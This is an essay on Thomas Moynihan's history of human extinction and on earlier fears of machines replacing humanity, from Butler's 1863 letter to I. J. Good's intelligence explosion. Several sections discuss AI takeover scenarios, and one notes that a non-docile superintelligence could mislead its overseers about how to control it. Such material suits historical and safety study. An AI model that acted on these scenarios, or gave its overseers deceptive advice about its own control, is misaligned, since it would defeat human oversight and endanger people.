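# Machine intelligence in Thomas Moynihan's history of human extinction

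## How Moynihan says humanity discovered its own extinction

Thomas Moynihan is a historian of ideas in the United Kingdom who studies how people came to believe that the human species could die out. In his 2020 book *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction*, he argues that this belief is modern. In his account, scientists and philosophers of the Enlightenment (about 1650 to 1800) made human extinction thinkable, and older religious prophecies of the end of the world did not describe human extinction. Thinking machines appear only late and briefly in this history, which mostly concerns comets, fossils, aliens and bombs.

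Moynihan had already written about the subject in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019), and in an article for the journal *Futures*, *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020). He worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded, and later became a research affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to his staff profile there, his current book project is about how present accidents can scar the whole future of life on Earth.

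The Hear This Idea podcast's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* recounts that Moynihan trained in literary criticism among scholars who used history mainly to discredit present values, and that he went looking for a clear case of progress instead. He found hundreds of books on apocalypse and none on extinction. *X-Risk* is therefore an argument for progress as well as a history, and Tyler Harper called it "wildly Panglossian" in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Elites Against Extinction* (2021).

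Bostrom introduced the term *existential risk* in 2002 to mean a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically limiting humanity's potential. The second category includes outcomes in which people survive, such as a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Moynihan's history is mostly about extinction.

### Indestructible value

People have always told stories about the end of the world, so Moynihan has to explain why the idea of human extinction is recent. He points to an assumption he calls the indestructibility of value. In an essay for *TANK* magazine, he writes that for most of Western history, people assumed the total amount of good in the universe was constant, whatever humans did. They thought a city or a species could vanish, but the loss was local, and something would make up for it at another time or on another world.

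The belief that humanity could not disappear for good rested on the principle of plenitude, the doctrine that whatever can happen will happen. On this view, no possibility stays unrealised forever, so humans, whose existence shows that they are possible, would always return after dying out.

Aristotle is the main ancient example. Around 350 BC he wrote that people had probably developed each art and science to the full and lost it again, infinitely many times. On that view, discovery is a kind of remembering, no danger can be wholly new, and a civilisation that perishes will eventually return. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, a timeline he adapted from the book, does not count the Roman poet Lucretius as an exception. Lucretius was a materialist and wrote of humankind perishing, but on Moynihan's reading he also thought that nature never truly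 destroys anything and that time replaces every loss.

The scientific revolution did not end the belief. Astronomers of the early 1600s saw spots on the sun and inferred that suns decay, and that whole planetary systems might die with them. The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle replied in 1686 that nature replaces the stars that disappear, and that no species ever truly goes extinct. Writers of the time commonly supposed that other planets had people on them too. Moynihan calls the resulting mood, which he dates from 1600 to 1800, "cosmic nonchalance". In The Conversation's *The end of the world* (2019), he cites a British astronomer who wrote in 1750 that the destruction of Earth would matter as little as births and deaths do on it. These writers could picture a dead planet but saw no reason to think the loss would be permanent.

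It is hard to prove from quotations what nearly everyone in the West believed for two thousand years, and Moynihan admitted to sweeping generalisation in FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*. But Émile Torres, another historian of the idea, has reached the same conclusion, writing in Salon (2023) that only about two centuries ago nearly everyone in the Western world would have called human extinction impossible. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) adds that even people who allowed for extinction still thought humanity indestructible, which fits Lucretius well.

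### Fossils, populations and odds

In the *Futures* article Moynihan credits three sciences with breaking the old assumption: geology, demography and probability.

Medieval scholars thought fossils were jokes of nature, stones that happened to look like animals. Leonardo da Vinci and a few others recognised them as traces of living things, which raised the question of where the living versions had gone. When the fossils were shells, naturalists could answer that the animals still lived on some unexplored sea floor. That answer was less plausible for large land animals such as mammoths, and by the 1740s huge bones from Siberia and America were puzzling naturalists. Thomas Jefferson insisted into the 1790s that mammoths still roamed the American wilderness, but by 1800 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species.

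Biologists now separate extirpation, the loss of a species from one place, from extinction, its loss everywhere and forever. Moynihan said on the FUTURES Podcast that earlier naturalists had only the first concept. The dodo died out in the 1600s, he said, and people took about 200 years to notice that it had gone for good. Geologists also reached layers of rock with no fossils. If Earth had once been lifeless, people could no longer simply presume that every other planet had life, or count on finding it on the other worlds Fontenelle had described.

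Fossils alone did not settle the question of human extinction. When someone at a dinner party in the 1760s asked the philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would go extinct, he said yes, but that they would evolve again after several million years.

Meanwhile, demographers began to treat humanity as a single population that could grow, shrink or die out. In 1721 Montesquieu wrote of the human race ending through infertility. Carl Linnaeus listed *Homo sapiens* in his catalogue of animals in 1758, and in the same decade David Hume wrote that humans would share the fate of every other animal and vegetable. The decisive step in Moynihan's timeline came in the 1770s, when the French materialist Baron d'Holbach contradicted Fontenelle outright by writing that if Earth were gone, the human species would irreversibly disappear with it.

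Probability gave people a way to reason about something that had never happened. Aristotle had held that we know only what has already been actual, and nobody can have observed the extinction of their own species. Moynihan traces the solution to theologians. Around 1100, the Persian thinker al-Ghazali discussed possibilities in terms of whether they were logically coherent, even if nobody had encountered them before. William of Ockham later considered a possible world without human minds, though he trusted God never to make one. Gerolamo Cardano founded a mathematics of chance on dice in 1564, and Thomas Bayes's rules, published in 1763, covered how to reason about the probability of an event before any trials.

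Ten years after that, the astronomer Joseph Lalande computed the chance that a comet would hit Earth. Pierre-Simon Laplace remarked in 1796 that the chance is low but accumulates over long periods. If a collision has probability *p* in any one year, and the years are independent, the probability of at least one collision in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An annual risk of one in a million comes to about 63 percent over a million years. Laplace was still confident that civilisation would re-emerge after a collision.

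Fossils and calculations could not show that extinction would be a loss, so Moynihan turns to moral philosophy, and above all to Immanuel Kant, who in 1781 criticised the habit of letting moral wishes distort theories of nature. Wanting the universe to conserve what people value is no evidence that it does. If value is, as Moynihan put it on the FUTURES Podcast, "something made", then it ends when its makers do. He thinks this recognition was decisive, and that people began to treat extinction as possible only once they saw how bad it would be. His own dates fit this claim loosely. Lalande made his comet calculations eight years before Kant's first *Critique*, and Moynihan spreads the moral insight over a century and a half, which makes the order hard to check.

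Kant worried that a more intelligent offshoot of humanity might displace the rest. Other writers later had the same fear about machines.

### Apocalypse and extinction

Critics often call worry about existential risk a modern version of a religious idea. Moynihan replies by distinguishing two kinds of ending. One is an apocalypse, which he defines as an end of the world that reveals a purpose or delivers a judgement. The Greek source of the word means "unveiling", and "doom" in English once meant judgement. On the Christian Judgement Day, God sorts good souls from bad, so justice is finally done, and the souls live on.

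Moynihan uses "extinction" to mean the end of the human species in a universe that continues without it, where the event has no meaning and nobody is left to draw a lesson from it. Apocalypse, he writes, provides "a sense of an ending", while extinction "anticipates the ending of sense" (quoted from the book by Hear This Idea).

Moynihan considers Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a pandemic kills humanity while the rest of nature continues, the first proper depiction of human extinction. He thinks most films about the end of the world do not qualify because they leave a survivor, or at least an alien, to look at the ruins, so the ruins are still part of somebody's history.

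People who think extinction would be an accident can try to estimate the risk and prevent it, while believers in a fixed and just apocalypse can only wait. The French diplomat Benoît de Maillet suggested engineering the planet against climate collapse as early as the 1720s, according to The Conversation, and Lord Byron imagined people using steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Many of their contemporaries found such ideas funny. An 1816 newspaper article listed the new scientific threats, from global cooling to rising seas, and concluded, "Here, then, is a very rational end of the world!" Moynihan reads the article as satire and as evidence that the idea had become common enough to mock.

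### From comets to bombs

Moynihan estimates on the FUTURES Podcast that people have worried about extinction through natural disaster since about 1750, and about causing it themselves only since about 1900, with a few earlier exceptions. Concern grew unevenly. In the 1830s, scientists came to prefer explanations based on slow, regular change to those based on sudden catastrophe, which Moynihan thinks held back research on large disasters for over a century. After Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, many people believed evolution would keep improving humanity and feared degeneration more than death.

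The earliest exception he has found is the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky, who in 1844 imagined an overcrowded humanity blowing itself up after exhausting its resources. Moynihan calls human extinction through human action *omnicide*. The First World War led many more intellectuals, including Winston Churchill, to consider omnicide, but no weapon of the time could have caused it.

Nuclear weapons changed that. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth, but work on the bomb continued. In 1950 Leo Szilard described a cobalt bomb that could wipe out life on Earth. Moynihan writes that extinction became a policy issue for the first time, and that *anthropogenic risks*, dangers created by human activity, replaced natural ones as the main concern. Also in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions at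 Los Alamos where all the aliens were. Nobody has found any, so people could no longer be sure of the old consolation that other beings would carry on after humanity.

The consolation persisted nonetheless. In 1958 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that a worldwide victory for despotism would be better than nuclear annihilation, because people can recover from despotism. The philosopher Sidney Hook denied that anyone owes anything to people not yet born. He wrote that if there were souls waiting to be born, they might "become embodied elsewhere". Moynihan considers this theological because it leaves human responsibilities to the heavens. But Hook meant the remark as a jab at Russell's theology, so it is weaker evidence of the old belief than Fontenelle's plain statement.

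Derek Parfit gave the clearest version of the argument in 1984. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would say the opposite. His reason was that the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation might have a billion years ahead of it. On this reasoning, extinction is a different kind of loss from even the largest massacre. Bostrom later based the study of existential risk on this argument.

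### AI as a late entry

In this scheme, AI is one more human-made risk, alongside engineered viruses and nanotechnology. Four of the 66 entries in Moynihan's timeline concern AI: the start of the research field in the 1950s, I. J. Good's 1965 speculation about a self-improving machine, a thought experiment from 2000 by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the rise of deep learning in the 2010s. In Minsky's thought experiment, a machine trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a major open problem in mathematics, converts all the matter in the solar system, including people, into computing hardware. The deaths are a side effect of the task and involve no hostility toward people. Moynihan makes the same point in The Conversation, where he mentions in passing that a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, could wipe people out by accident.

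He has said little more than that. On the FUTURES Podcast he said that AI was developing quite fast, that this might not continue, and that the field had gone through booms and busts before. The stronger statements that circulate with his work come from other people. His publisher, Urbanomic, mentions "prophecies of evil AI superintelligences" in its description of his book. The article by Hear This Idea includes a table of the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which give unaligned AI about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, compared with one in a thousand for nuclear war. The article's warning about a superintelligent agent with the wrong values comes from the hosts.

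AI is a human product, like the bomb, and has no precedent, like the comet, so nobody can estimate its danger by counting past cases. If a comet or a nuclear war killed everyone, nobody on Earth could judge anything good or bad, but a machine that took humanity's place perhaps could. Moynihan's timeline does not include this possibility. Its entry for 1863 is the recognition of Neanderthal man as an extinct species, and it omits Samuel Butler's letter of the same year on machines as the successors of humans.

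## Samuel Butler and the fear of being replaced by machines

Samuel Butler was an English writer who spent about five years of his twenties in New Zealand, where he read *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. In it, Butler says that people are building their own successors as rulers of the Earth.

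Writers on AI often treat Butler's letter as the first warning about AI. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) begins with it, and it recently circulated on social media, according to TechSpot's *In 1863, one man warned us about AI*. The machines in the letter are kind to people, who live on under their rule, so the newsletter Pessimists Archive is wrong to say, in *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, that Butler expected "hostile creatures".

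### The argument of the letter

Butler begins by comparing the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He concludes that machines have advanced far faster than animals or plants. He calls them a new kingdom of nature, which has followed the animal kingdom as the animal kingdom followed the vegetable.

Butler then looks for evolution among machines. In Darwin's theory, living things vary, and natural selection determines which variants leave descendants. Butler writes that machines are selected by their usefulness to people, who copy the designs that serve them and drop the rest. Some machines even have rudimentary organs, useless parts left over from an older design. His main example is the watch, a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. If everyone came to use watches, he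 suggests, clocks might go extinct as the great reptiles did.

In Butler's view, humans are therefore breeding machines for more and more power and self-regulation. He expects self-regulation to do for machines what intellect has done for people. He predicts that humans will eventually become the inferior race, weaker than the machines and worse at controlling themselves, and that the machines will feel no greed, jealousy or shame.

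Butler compares the future of humans to that of horses and dogs. He writes that man "will continue to exist, nay even to improve", and will probably be better off tame than wild. The machines will need people to fuel them, mend them and build new ones, so they will look after people as farmers look after livestock. Butler is describing succession, in which machines replace humans as the dominant power on Earth. He mentions human extinction only to point out how badly the machines would fare after it.

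This comfort lasts only as long as machines need people. Butler admits that machines may one day reproduce without human help, because people would like them to and because factories already use machines to make machines. He does not say how the machines would treat people after that.

The letter ends abruptly with a call to war. More people are tending machines every day, Butler writes, and it is only a matter of time before the machines are supreme, so "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". He wants people to destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. To anyone who objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves humans are already slaves. That reply makes his position impossible to refute, since every practical difficulty becomes evidence for it. The call to war also fits poorly with the rest of the letter. If tame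 humans will be happier than wild ones, their welfare is no reason to destroy the machines, and Butler can object only to the loss of mastery itself.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk is broad enough that it might cover the future Butler imagined, in which machines keep humans as contented livestock. Vold and Harris found only one writer, Moynihan, who restricts the term to extinction. By his definition, Butler's letter does not describe an existential risk, which may be why Moynihan left it out of his timeline.

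### Satire and *Erewhon*

Much of the letter is plainly a joke. Butler lists the miseries that machines will escape in phrases from Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech, imagines a fertile marriage between two steam engines, and claims that humans' meat-eating has made animals happier on the whole.

Butler later said that he had not meant any of this seriously. In 1872 he published *Erewhon*, a novel with three chapters about machines, which some reviewers took for mockery of Darwin. Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to apologise. He called the theory that machines will supplant humans "obviously absurd" and said that he had first worked it out "for mere fun". He explained that his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defends Christianity by pointing to parallels in nature. Samuel Butler wanted to show how plausible an absurd idea can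 become with a little ingenuity and distortion. In his preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he again described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". Darwin seems to have borne no grudge, since Butler visited eight days after the letter, according to an entry in Emma Darwin's diary cited by the Darwin Correspondence Project.

Butler had a reason to play the idea down to Darwin, whom he admired and feared he had offended. He had also spent nine years on it. In July 1865 he published a longer version of the letter in a London paper, *The Reasoner*. The same month The Press printed *Lucubratio Ebria*, in which he argued instead that machines are extensions of the human body and improve the people who use them. He recalled in 1901 that this second view had led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still thought "quite sound". So Butler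 took machines seriously as part of human evolution, but there is little evidence that he expected them to take over.

The narrator of *Erewhon* visits an unknown country whose people once destroyed their advanced machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it, *The Book of the Machines*. Butler gives its fictional author better arguments than he gave Cellarius. The first is that machines' having little consciousness now does not guarantee that they will never develop more. An observer of the early Earth, when it was a hot, lifeless ball, would have wrongly denied that it could ever produce a conscious being.

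The fictional author then gives the example of a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots toward the light although it has no eyes or brain. If such mechanical behaviour already involves some consciousness, machines may have the beginnings of it too. If it involves none, then conscious humans descend from things without consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from today's machines. This shows that machine consciousness is possible, though not that it is likely.

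He insists that he fears the speed at which machines are advancing, not any existing machine. Conscious beings, he supposes, have existed for some twenty million years, while machines have made their great advances in the last thousand. He would destroy the most advanced machines at once, even though they are harmless, because people may not be able to stop their development later. He also does not think it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense, whereas Butler had written in 1863 that machines would be humanity's moral superiors.

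Taylor and Dorin's (2018) history of the idea of evolving machines, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, traces two more changes in Butler's thinking. In the letter, Butler writes that machines cannot yet breed, but in *Erewhon* he argues that they already do so collectively, because machines make nearly all other machines. He argues that needing human help does not mean machines lack a reproductive system, just as flowers have one even though they need bees.

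*Erewhon* also changes what happens to humans. People improve machines because it pays, and the machines live off this greed like parasites. Once machines have made the weak as capable as the strong, natural selection no longer favours strong bodies. Butler's author fears that the human body will become "purely rudimentary", whereas in the letter machines had the rudimentary organs. According to Moynihan, this fear of degeneration displaced the fear of extinction after Darwin.

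### Obsolescence and parasites

In *X-Risk*, Moynihan quotes Butler's line that the "servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". The line comes from the machine chapters of *Erewhon* and does not appear in the letter. Moynihan's reading also suits the novel better than the letter. Moynihan writes that people begin by using machines as a means of adapting the world to their own ends, but finish by adapting themselves to the machines, which become their masters.

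Moynihan connects this to Günther Anders, a German philosopher of technology who took up the theme about a century later. Anders thought that people who hand everything over to machines for convenience are building a "world without us". Moynihan calls the result extinction by obsolescence and explains it by saying that evolution discards what no longer has a use.

Anders thus goes a step further than Butler in 1863. Butler's machines keep people because they need them, and they would lose that reason if the need disappeared. But superfluous people would not necessarily die out. They could live in comfort for a very long time if the machines went on feeding them. Butler left open whether the machines would do so.

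Anders also called technology a "skin cancer" on the planet, living off the biosphere like a parasite. According to Moynihan, Anders wrote this hours after treatment for the lung tumour that later killed him. Moynihan presents it as a reversal of earlier writers, who had described humans as parasites on technology. However, Butler had already described machines as the parasites in parts of *Erewhon*.

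Moynihan then adds his own example of a parasite, *Sacculina*, a barnacle that infects crabs. It stops the crab from breeding and grows its brood where the crab would carry eggs, and the crab cares for the brood as if it were the crab's own. Moynihan suggests that industry similarly attracts people with artificial pleasures, "from sugar to screens", and uses the effort they might have spent on children to spread itself, while human fertility collapses.

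Victorian writers had also used barnacles as a warning. The Spectator of 1 May 1880 discussed the zoologist Ray Lankester's suggestion that humanity might be degenerating as barnacles have. Barnacle larvae have organs of sight and touch that waste away in the adult. Moynihan's barnacle, unlike Lankester's, takes over the faculties of another animal.

The *Sacculina* comparison is vivid but weak as an argument. The barnacle evolved to sterilise crabs because barnacles that did so left more offspring. Industry has no offspring in that sense, and it needs workers and customers, so a collapse in human fertility would harm it. Birth rates may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to sugar or screens. Butler wrote his machine chapters to show how far a clever analogy can mislead people, and the barnacle comparison can be criticised on the same grounds.

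### Pawlowski's unconscious organism

In *Voyage au pays de la quatrième dimension* ("Journey to the Land of the Fourth Dimension", 1912), the French novelist Gaston de Pawlowski imagined a takeover with no particular machine in charge. Moynihan describes the novel in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* (2024), an essay for Noema magazine. People in the novel trade and cooperate across the world for their own purposes, and their combined activity gradually turns into a kind of living thing, as the activity of ants adds up to an anthill. They built machines to serve them, but increasingly they seem to exist to feed the machines. Pawlowski calls the new creature a Leviathan and compares people to the cells of its body.

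Nobody in the novel intends this or notices it happening. The Leviathan, which Moynihan calls "a planetary cuckoo", is unconscious and takes over the world without experiencing anything. The successors in Butler's letter at least have minds, which are perpetually calm. If Pawlowski's creature replaced humanity altogether, nobody would be left to enjoy what humans had lost.

Butler, Anders and Pawlowski all describe a gradual loss of control. Someone adopts a machine because it is useful, and others do the same to keep up. Jobs and habits come to depend on it, so giving it up gets harder every year. Eventually people cannot do without it, although nobody decided to hand over control. This can happen even if the machine is neither hostile nor clever. Butler complained that people in 1863 were already slaves to their engines, and those engines could not think. I. J. Good's argument of 1965,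 by contrast, requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

Vold and Harris divide the risks from AI into accidents, misuse and structural risks, which arise from the way a technology changes its surroundings. They cite Butler as a forerunner of fears about AI takeover, but the mechanism he describes is closest to a structural risk.

The weak point in Butler's argument is the step from depending on machines to being ruled by them. People have depended on wheat for thousands of years, and few would say that wheat rules them. Butler answers in the letter that machines, unlike crops, are gaining the power to regulate themselves. But a change this slow has no obvious moment when machines begin to rule, so it is hard to say what would show whether it had happened.

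### How typical Butler was

Taylor and Dorin's history shows that Butler was early, but that others of his time also wrote about machines making machines. In 1844, before Darwin had published his theory, Benjamin Disraeli described the awe of seeing this in his novel *Coningsby*. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a machine with a brain of wheels and connecting bands. Whenever two wheels turned at the same time, the band between them tightened, so the machine could learn associations. Marshall added that such machines might build others like themselves, with slight variations, and that natural selection would then favour those best at finding fuel. He was trying to explain the mind in physical terms, not to warn about machines.

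George Eliot came closer to Butler's fears in an 1879 dialogue, in which machines that reproduce and evolve put people out of work and leave them weak in mind and body. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and a worldwide Machine meets all their physical needs. They have grown feeble, and disaster comes because the Machine's repair system breaks down, not because anything tries to replace them.

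Other writers did imagine violence. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a scientist gives factory robots the capacity for pain and irritability, and they come to despise their makers and rise against them. The robots cannot reproduce without a secret formula, which the besieged humans try to bargain with. Čapek is the only author in the survey who looks closely at whether people could control how machines reproduce. Most of the others thought the evolution of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable.

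Some writers did not mind the prospect of machines replacing humans. In *The Last Evolution*, a 1932 story by the American writer John W. Campbell, humans and machines live together peacefully until invaders from another solar system wipe out humanity. The last two people take comfort that the machines, the children of men, will carry on. The physicist J. D. Bernal wrote in 1929 that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end" and hoped that people would merge with their machines, much as Butler had suggested in *Lucubratio Ebria*.

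Taylor and Dorin conclude that displacement by intelligent machines was the most prominent fear in these works, so Butler's question was typical of the writers they studied. His mixed feelings were typical too, since nearly all the writers who described a happy partnership with machines also described worse outcomes. But the survey covers only writers who imagined machines that reproduce and evolve, and it does not measure how many people shared their worries. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and do not mention Pawlowski. They also warn that the works, mostly by young white men, may be skewed toward pessimism.

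Taylor and Dorin call present debates about AI the continuation of a conversation more than 150 years old. The word "conversation" fits some of these writers. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and Butler accused Eliot of copying *Erewhon*, though Taylor and Dorin think the truth is more complicated. Marshall, however, read his paper to a small debating club in Cambridge, and it wasn't published until 1994.

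## World brains and the intelligence explosion

Moynihan's November 2024 essay for Noema describes Pawlowski's Leviathan. It is mostly about a wider idea: several writers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries thought people and their machines were growing together into a single brain the size of the planet. Some welcomed this and others dreaded it.

### Superorganisms

The idea owed much to the study of insects. A superorganism is a group of organisms, such as an ant colony, so integrated that it acts like one organism. From 1905 the South African writer Eugène Marais watched termites near Pretoria and concluded that a termite mound is "a single animal". He compared the workers to its blood, the soldiers to its immune system and the fungi that termites farm to its digestive organs. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler made the idea of the superorganism popular.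 He first used the word in a humorous speech of 1919, in which he pretended to read letters from a termite king.

Wheeler also noticed that worker ants had lost their wings, their fertility and the organs that let their ancestors live alone, and that their brains had shrunk. He disliked the thought that humanity might go the same way. Moynihan connects this to a later theory by the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, who held that evolution has several times joined separate living things into a larger individual, and that the parts lose their independence each time. The mitochondria that power human cells, for example, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own.

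In 1852 the American geologist James Dwight Dana claimed that all animal life tends to evolve bigger heads. Darwin dismissed the theory as "madness", but it became popular. Other writers found signs of a growing brain in technology. In 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp printed a cross-section of a telegraph cable beside one of a nerve to show how alike they were. Vernadsky and Teilhard de Chardin later wrote of a noosphere, a layer of thought that reshapes the planet. In 1946 the philosopher Oliver Reiser argued that people could survive the atom bomb only by creating a "world-brain".

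These comparisons are weak evidence. A telegraph cable looks like a nerve because both are bundles of fibres that carry signals, but a network can carry signals without thinking.

### Britton's *Brain* and Russell's objection

In April 1930, actors in London performed *Brain: A Play of the Whole Earth* by Lionel Britton, a self-taught socialist who had gone to work in a factory at 13. In the play, the human race builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara. The brain outgrows the desert and comes to control all the world's activities and do all its thinking. People gradually lose their autonomy and act in unison, like the brain's nerve cells. At the end, the brain drifts through space and collides with a star, regretting that humankind did not collectivise sooner.

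Most critics hated the play. Britton meant the future it depicted to be a good one, and he hoped that after billions of years whole worlds would link up in the same way. The German novelist Paul Gurk described a similar future as a nightmare. In *Tuzub-37*, which he wrote in Nazi Berlin, people have merged into a uniform grey mass that flattens mountains, fills in the oceans and works toward the "procreation of machines by machines".

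Bertrand Russell admired Britton but objected to the politics of the play. He pointed out that a brain rules its body as an autocrat, and asked whether there is any reason to think that hair and nails like being cut. Nobody respects an inflamed appendix's right to self-determination. Russell meant that a whole can flourish at the expense of its parts, so a world brain might be wise and healthy and still dispose of people as a body disposes of hair. Britton could have answered that people who had truly merged would have no separate interests left to harm, but the people who must decide whether to build the brain have not merged and still have such interests.

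Moynihan credits Britton with the insight, which later helped to found AI research, that intelligence is something a system does. On this view, a mind need not be biological or housed in a single head. Moynihan goes further and calls a market a kind of intelligence. If he is right, a kind of planetary intelligence already exists, but this is a much weaker claim than Britton's, because a market has no plan and does not do people's thinking for them.

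### Moynihan on central control and human agency

Moynihan does not share Britton's enthusiasm. He writes that humanity's record of stupidity is a good reason to keep some of the present disorder, because many small errors may be easier to bear than the errors of a single world brain. His examples come from Soviet science. In 1927 the physicist Boris Weinberg published a fantasy in which an Earth Improvement Committee sets up a department to eradicate the oceans and finishes around the year 10,000. In 1940 the agronomist Viktor Sytin proposed sending 10,000 aeroplanes to paint Greenland black, to melt its ice and give farmers more land. Both men considered these schemes improvements, and a world government that agreed with them could have done enormous damage before anyone learned better.

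This argument works best when errors are independent, so that people in one country can learn from a disaster in another. It is weaker when small errors add up, as in climate change, which comes from countless separate decisions, or Pawlowski's Leviathan, which grew without a central planner. Moynihan acknowledges that emissions and pathogens cross borders. He mentions "planetary subsidiarity", in which each power goes to the lowest level of government able to use it, as one option between the current chaos and a world state.

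He also does not assume that the human individual is the final form of agency. He thinks that would be chauvinistic, since people invented the category only recently in the planet's history, and he wants to keep an open mind about larger agents. But he rejects authoritarian rule by humans, and agrees with Russell that we can learn nothing about how to govern a society from how a brain governs a body. He does not offer a way to distinguish a larger agent worth having from one like Pawlowski's, which feels nothing.

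In a 2025 interview with RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, Moynihan said that AI seems new because people imagine that thinking happens only inside brains, when in fact people have always learned from others and changed along with their tools. He called AI "an extension of that long-run process", meaning the way people and technology shape each other. That process is much older than the Enlightenment discovery of extinction.

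If things go well, Moynihan expects people to cooperate with AI systems and expects this to change people's own interests, but he does not expect a final utopia. He said that a world brain may not be feasible, but that individuals would necessarily lose some autonomy if global coordination became much closer. He declined to say how likely human extinction is.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers during the Second World War. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* contains a short argument that became one of the foundations of modern thinking about AI risk. The world brains of Britton and Reiser required the joint effort of humanity, but Good's argument begins with a single machine. It runs as follows:

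1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good* points out that Good raised the problem of control in a subordinate clause.

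The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not, because Good has shown only that the machine could design a better machine. He has not shown how long that would take, how much better the new machine would be, or whether the next improvement would be harder to find.

Whether there is an explosion depends on how long each redesign takes. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from Good, suppose that the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on. The total after *n* redesigns is 4(1 − (½)ⁿ) years, which approaches four but never reaches it, so any number of redesigns would fit into less than four years. If every redesign instead takes two years, ten of them take twenty years, and the machines keep improving without an explosion.

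Machines also need chips, electricity and testing, so redesign times could not shrink forever. If no redesign could take less than a month, the halving would stop after the fifth, and a new machine would then appear every month, which is still very fast. The size of the improvements also matters. If each redesign brought only half the gain of the one before, the total gain could never exceed twice the first one, however quickly the redesigns came.

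The proviso about docility has its own problem, because people would be relying on the machine to tell them how to control it. A docile machine might give honest advice, but one that was not docile could give bad advice, and people much less intelligent than the machine might not notice. So they would need some way of knowing that it was docile before they asked.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, part of an online collection of failed AI predictions, counts this as a miss. His argument is about what would happen after such a machine existed, so the missed date does not refute it. Good was more accurate about the method, since he expected the machine to rely on a very large artificial neural network, as today's leading AI models do.

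He opened the paper by writing that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, but in 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

### What Good adds to Butler

Butler had described machines making other machines, but in his account people decided which designs to keep. Good removed people from that role. In his argument, machines do the designing, so human needs and ingenuity no longer limit the pace.

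Butler imagined people growing dependent on machines over generations, slowly enough to notice what was happening even if they did nothing. An intelligence explosion might leave no time to learn from a first mistake, so people would have to work out beforehand how to control the machines. Good's argument also does not require anyone to become lazy or dependent. But it does not establish what an ultraintelligent machine would want, whereas Butler described at length how the machines would treat people.

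Good has one entry in Moynihan's timeline and one in Hear This Idea's, which is "largely taken" from *X-Risk*. Neither entry sets out the argument or mentions the proviso, but a timeline entry doesn't show how much the book itself says about Good.

Moynihan uses the word "sophidetonation", from the Greek for wisdom, in a passage of *X-Risk* on why nobody has heard from aliens. He writes that Teilhard saw sophidetonation as "an implosion inward rather than an explosion outward", in which intelligence centralises across a planet and then vanishes into a virtual world of its own making. Moynihan links this to the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky's idea that reason might refine itself out of existence. The word resembles Good's "intelligence explosion" and probably means a sudden, runaway growth of intelligence, but Moynihan neither defines it nor mentions Good in the passage. Because the passage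 is about whole civilisations, it would be a mistake to treat the word as his name for Good's hypothesis.

### AI research by AI in 2026

Good's argument starts with a machine that is better than people at everything intellectual. Less capable AI systems can also help design their successors, and in 2026 they were already doing so on a large scale.

In September the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried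 out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In February, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work.

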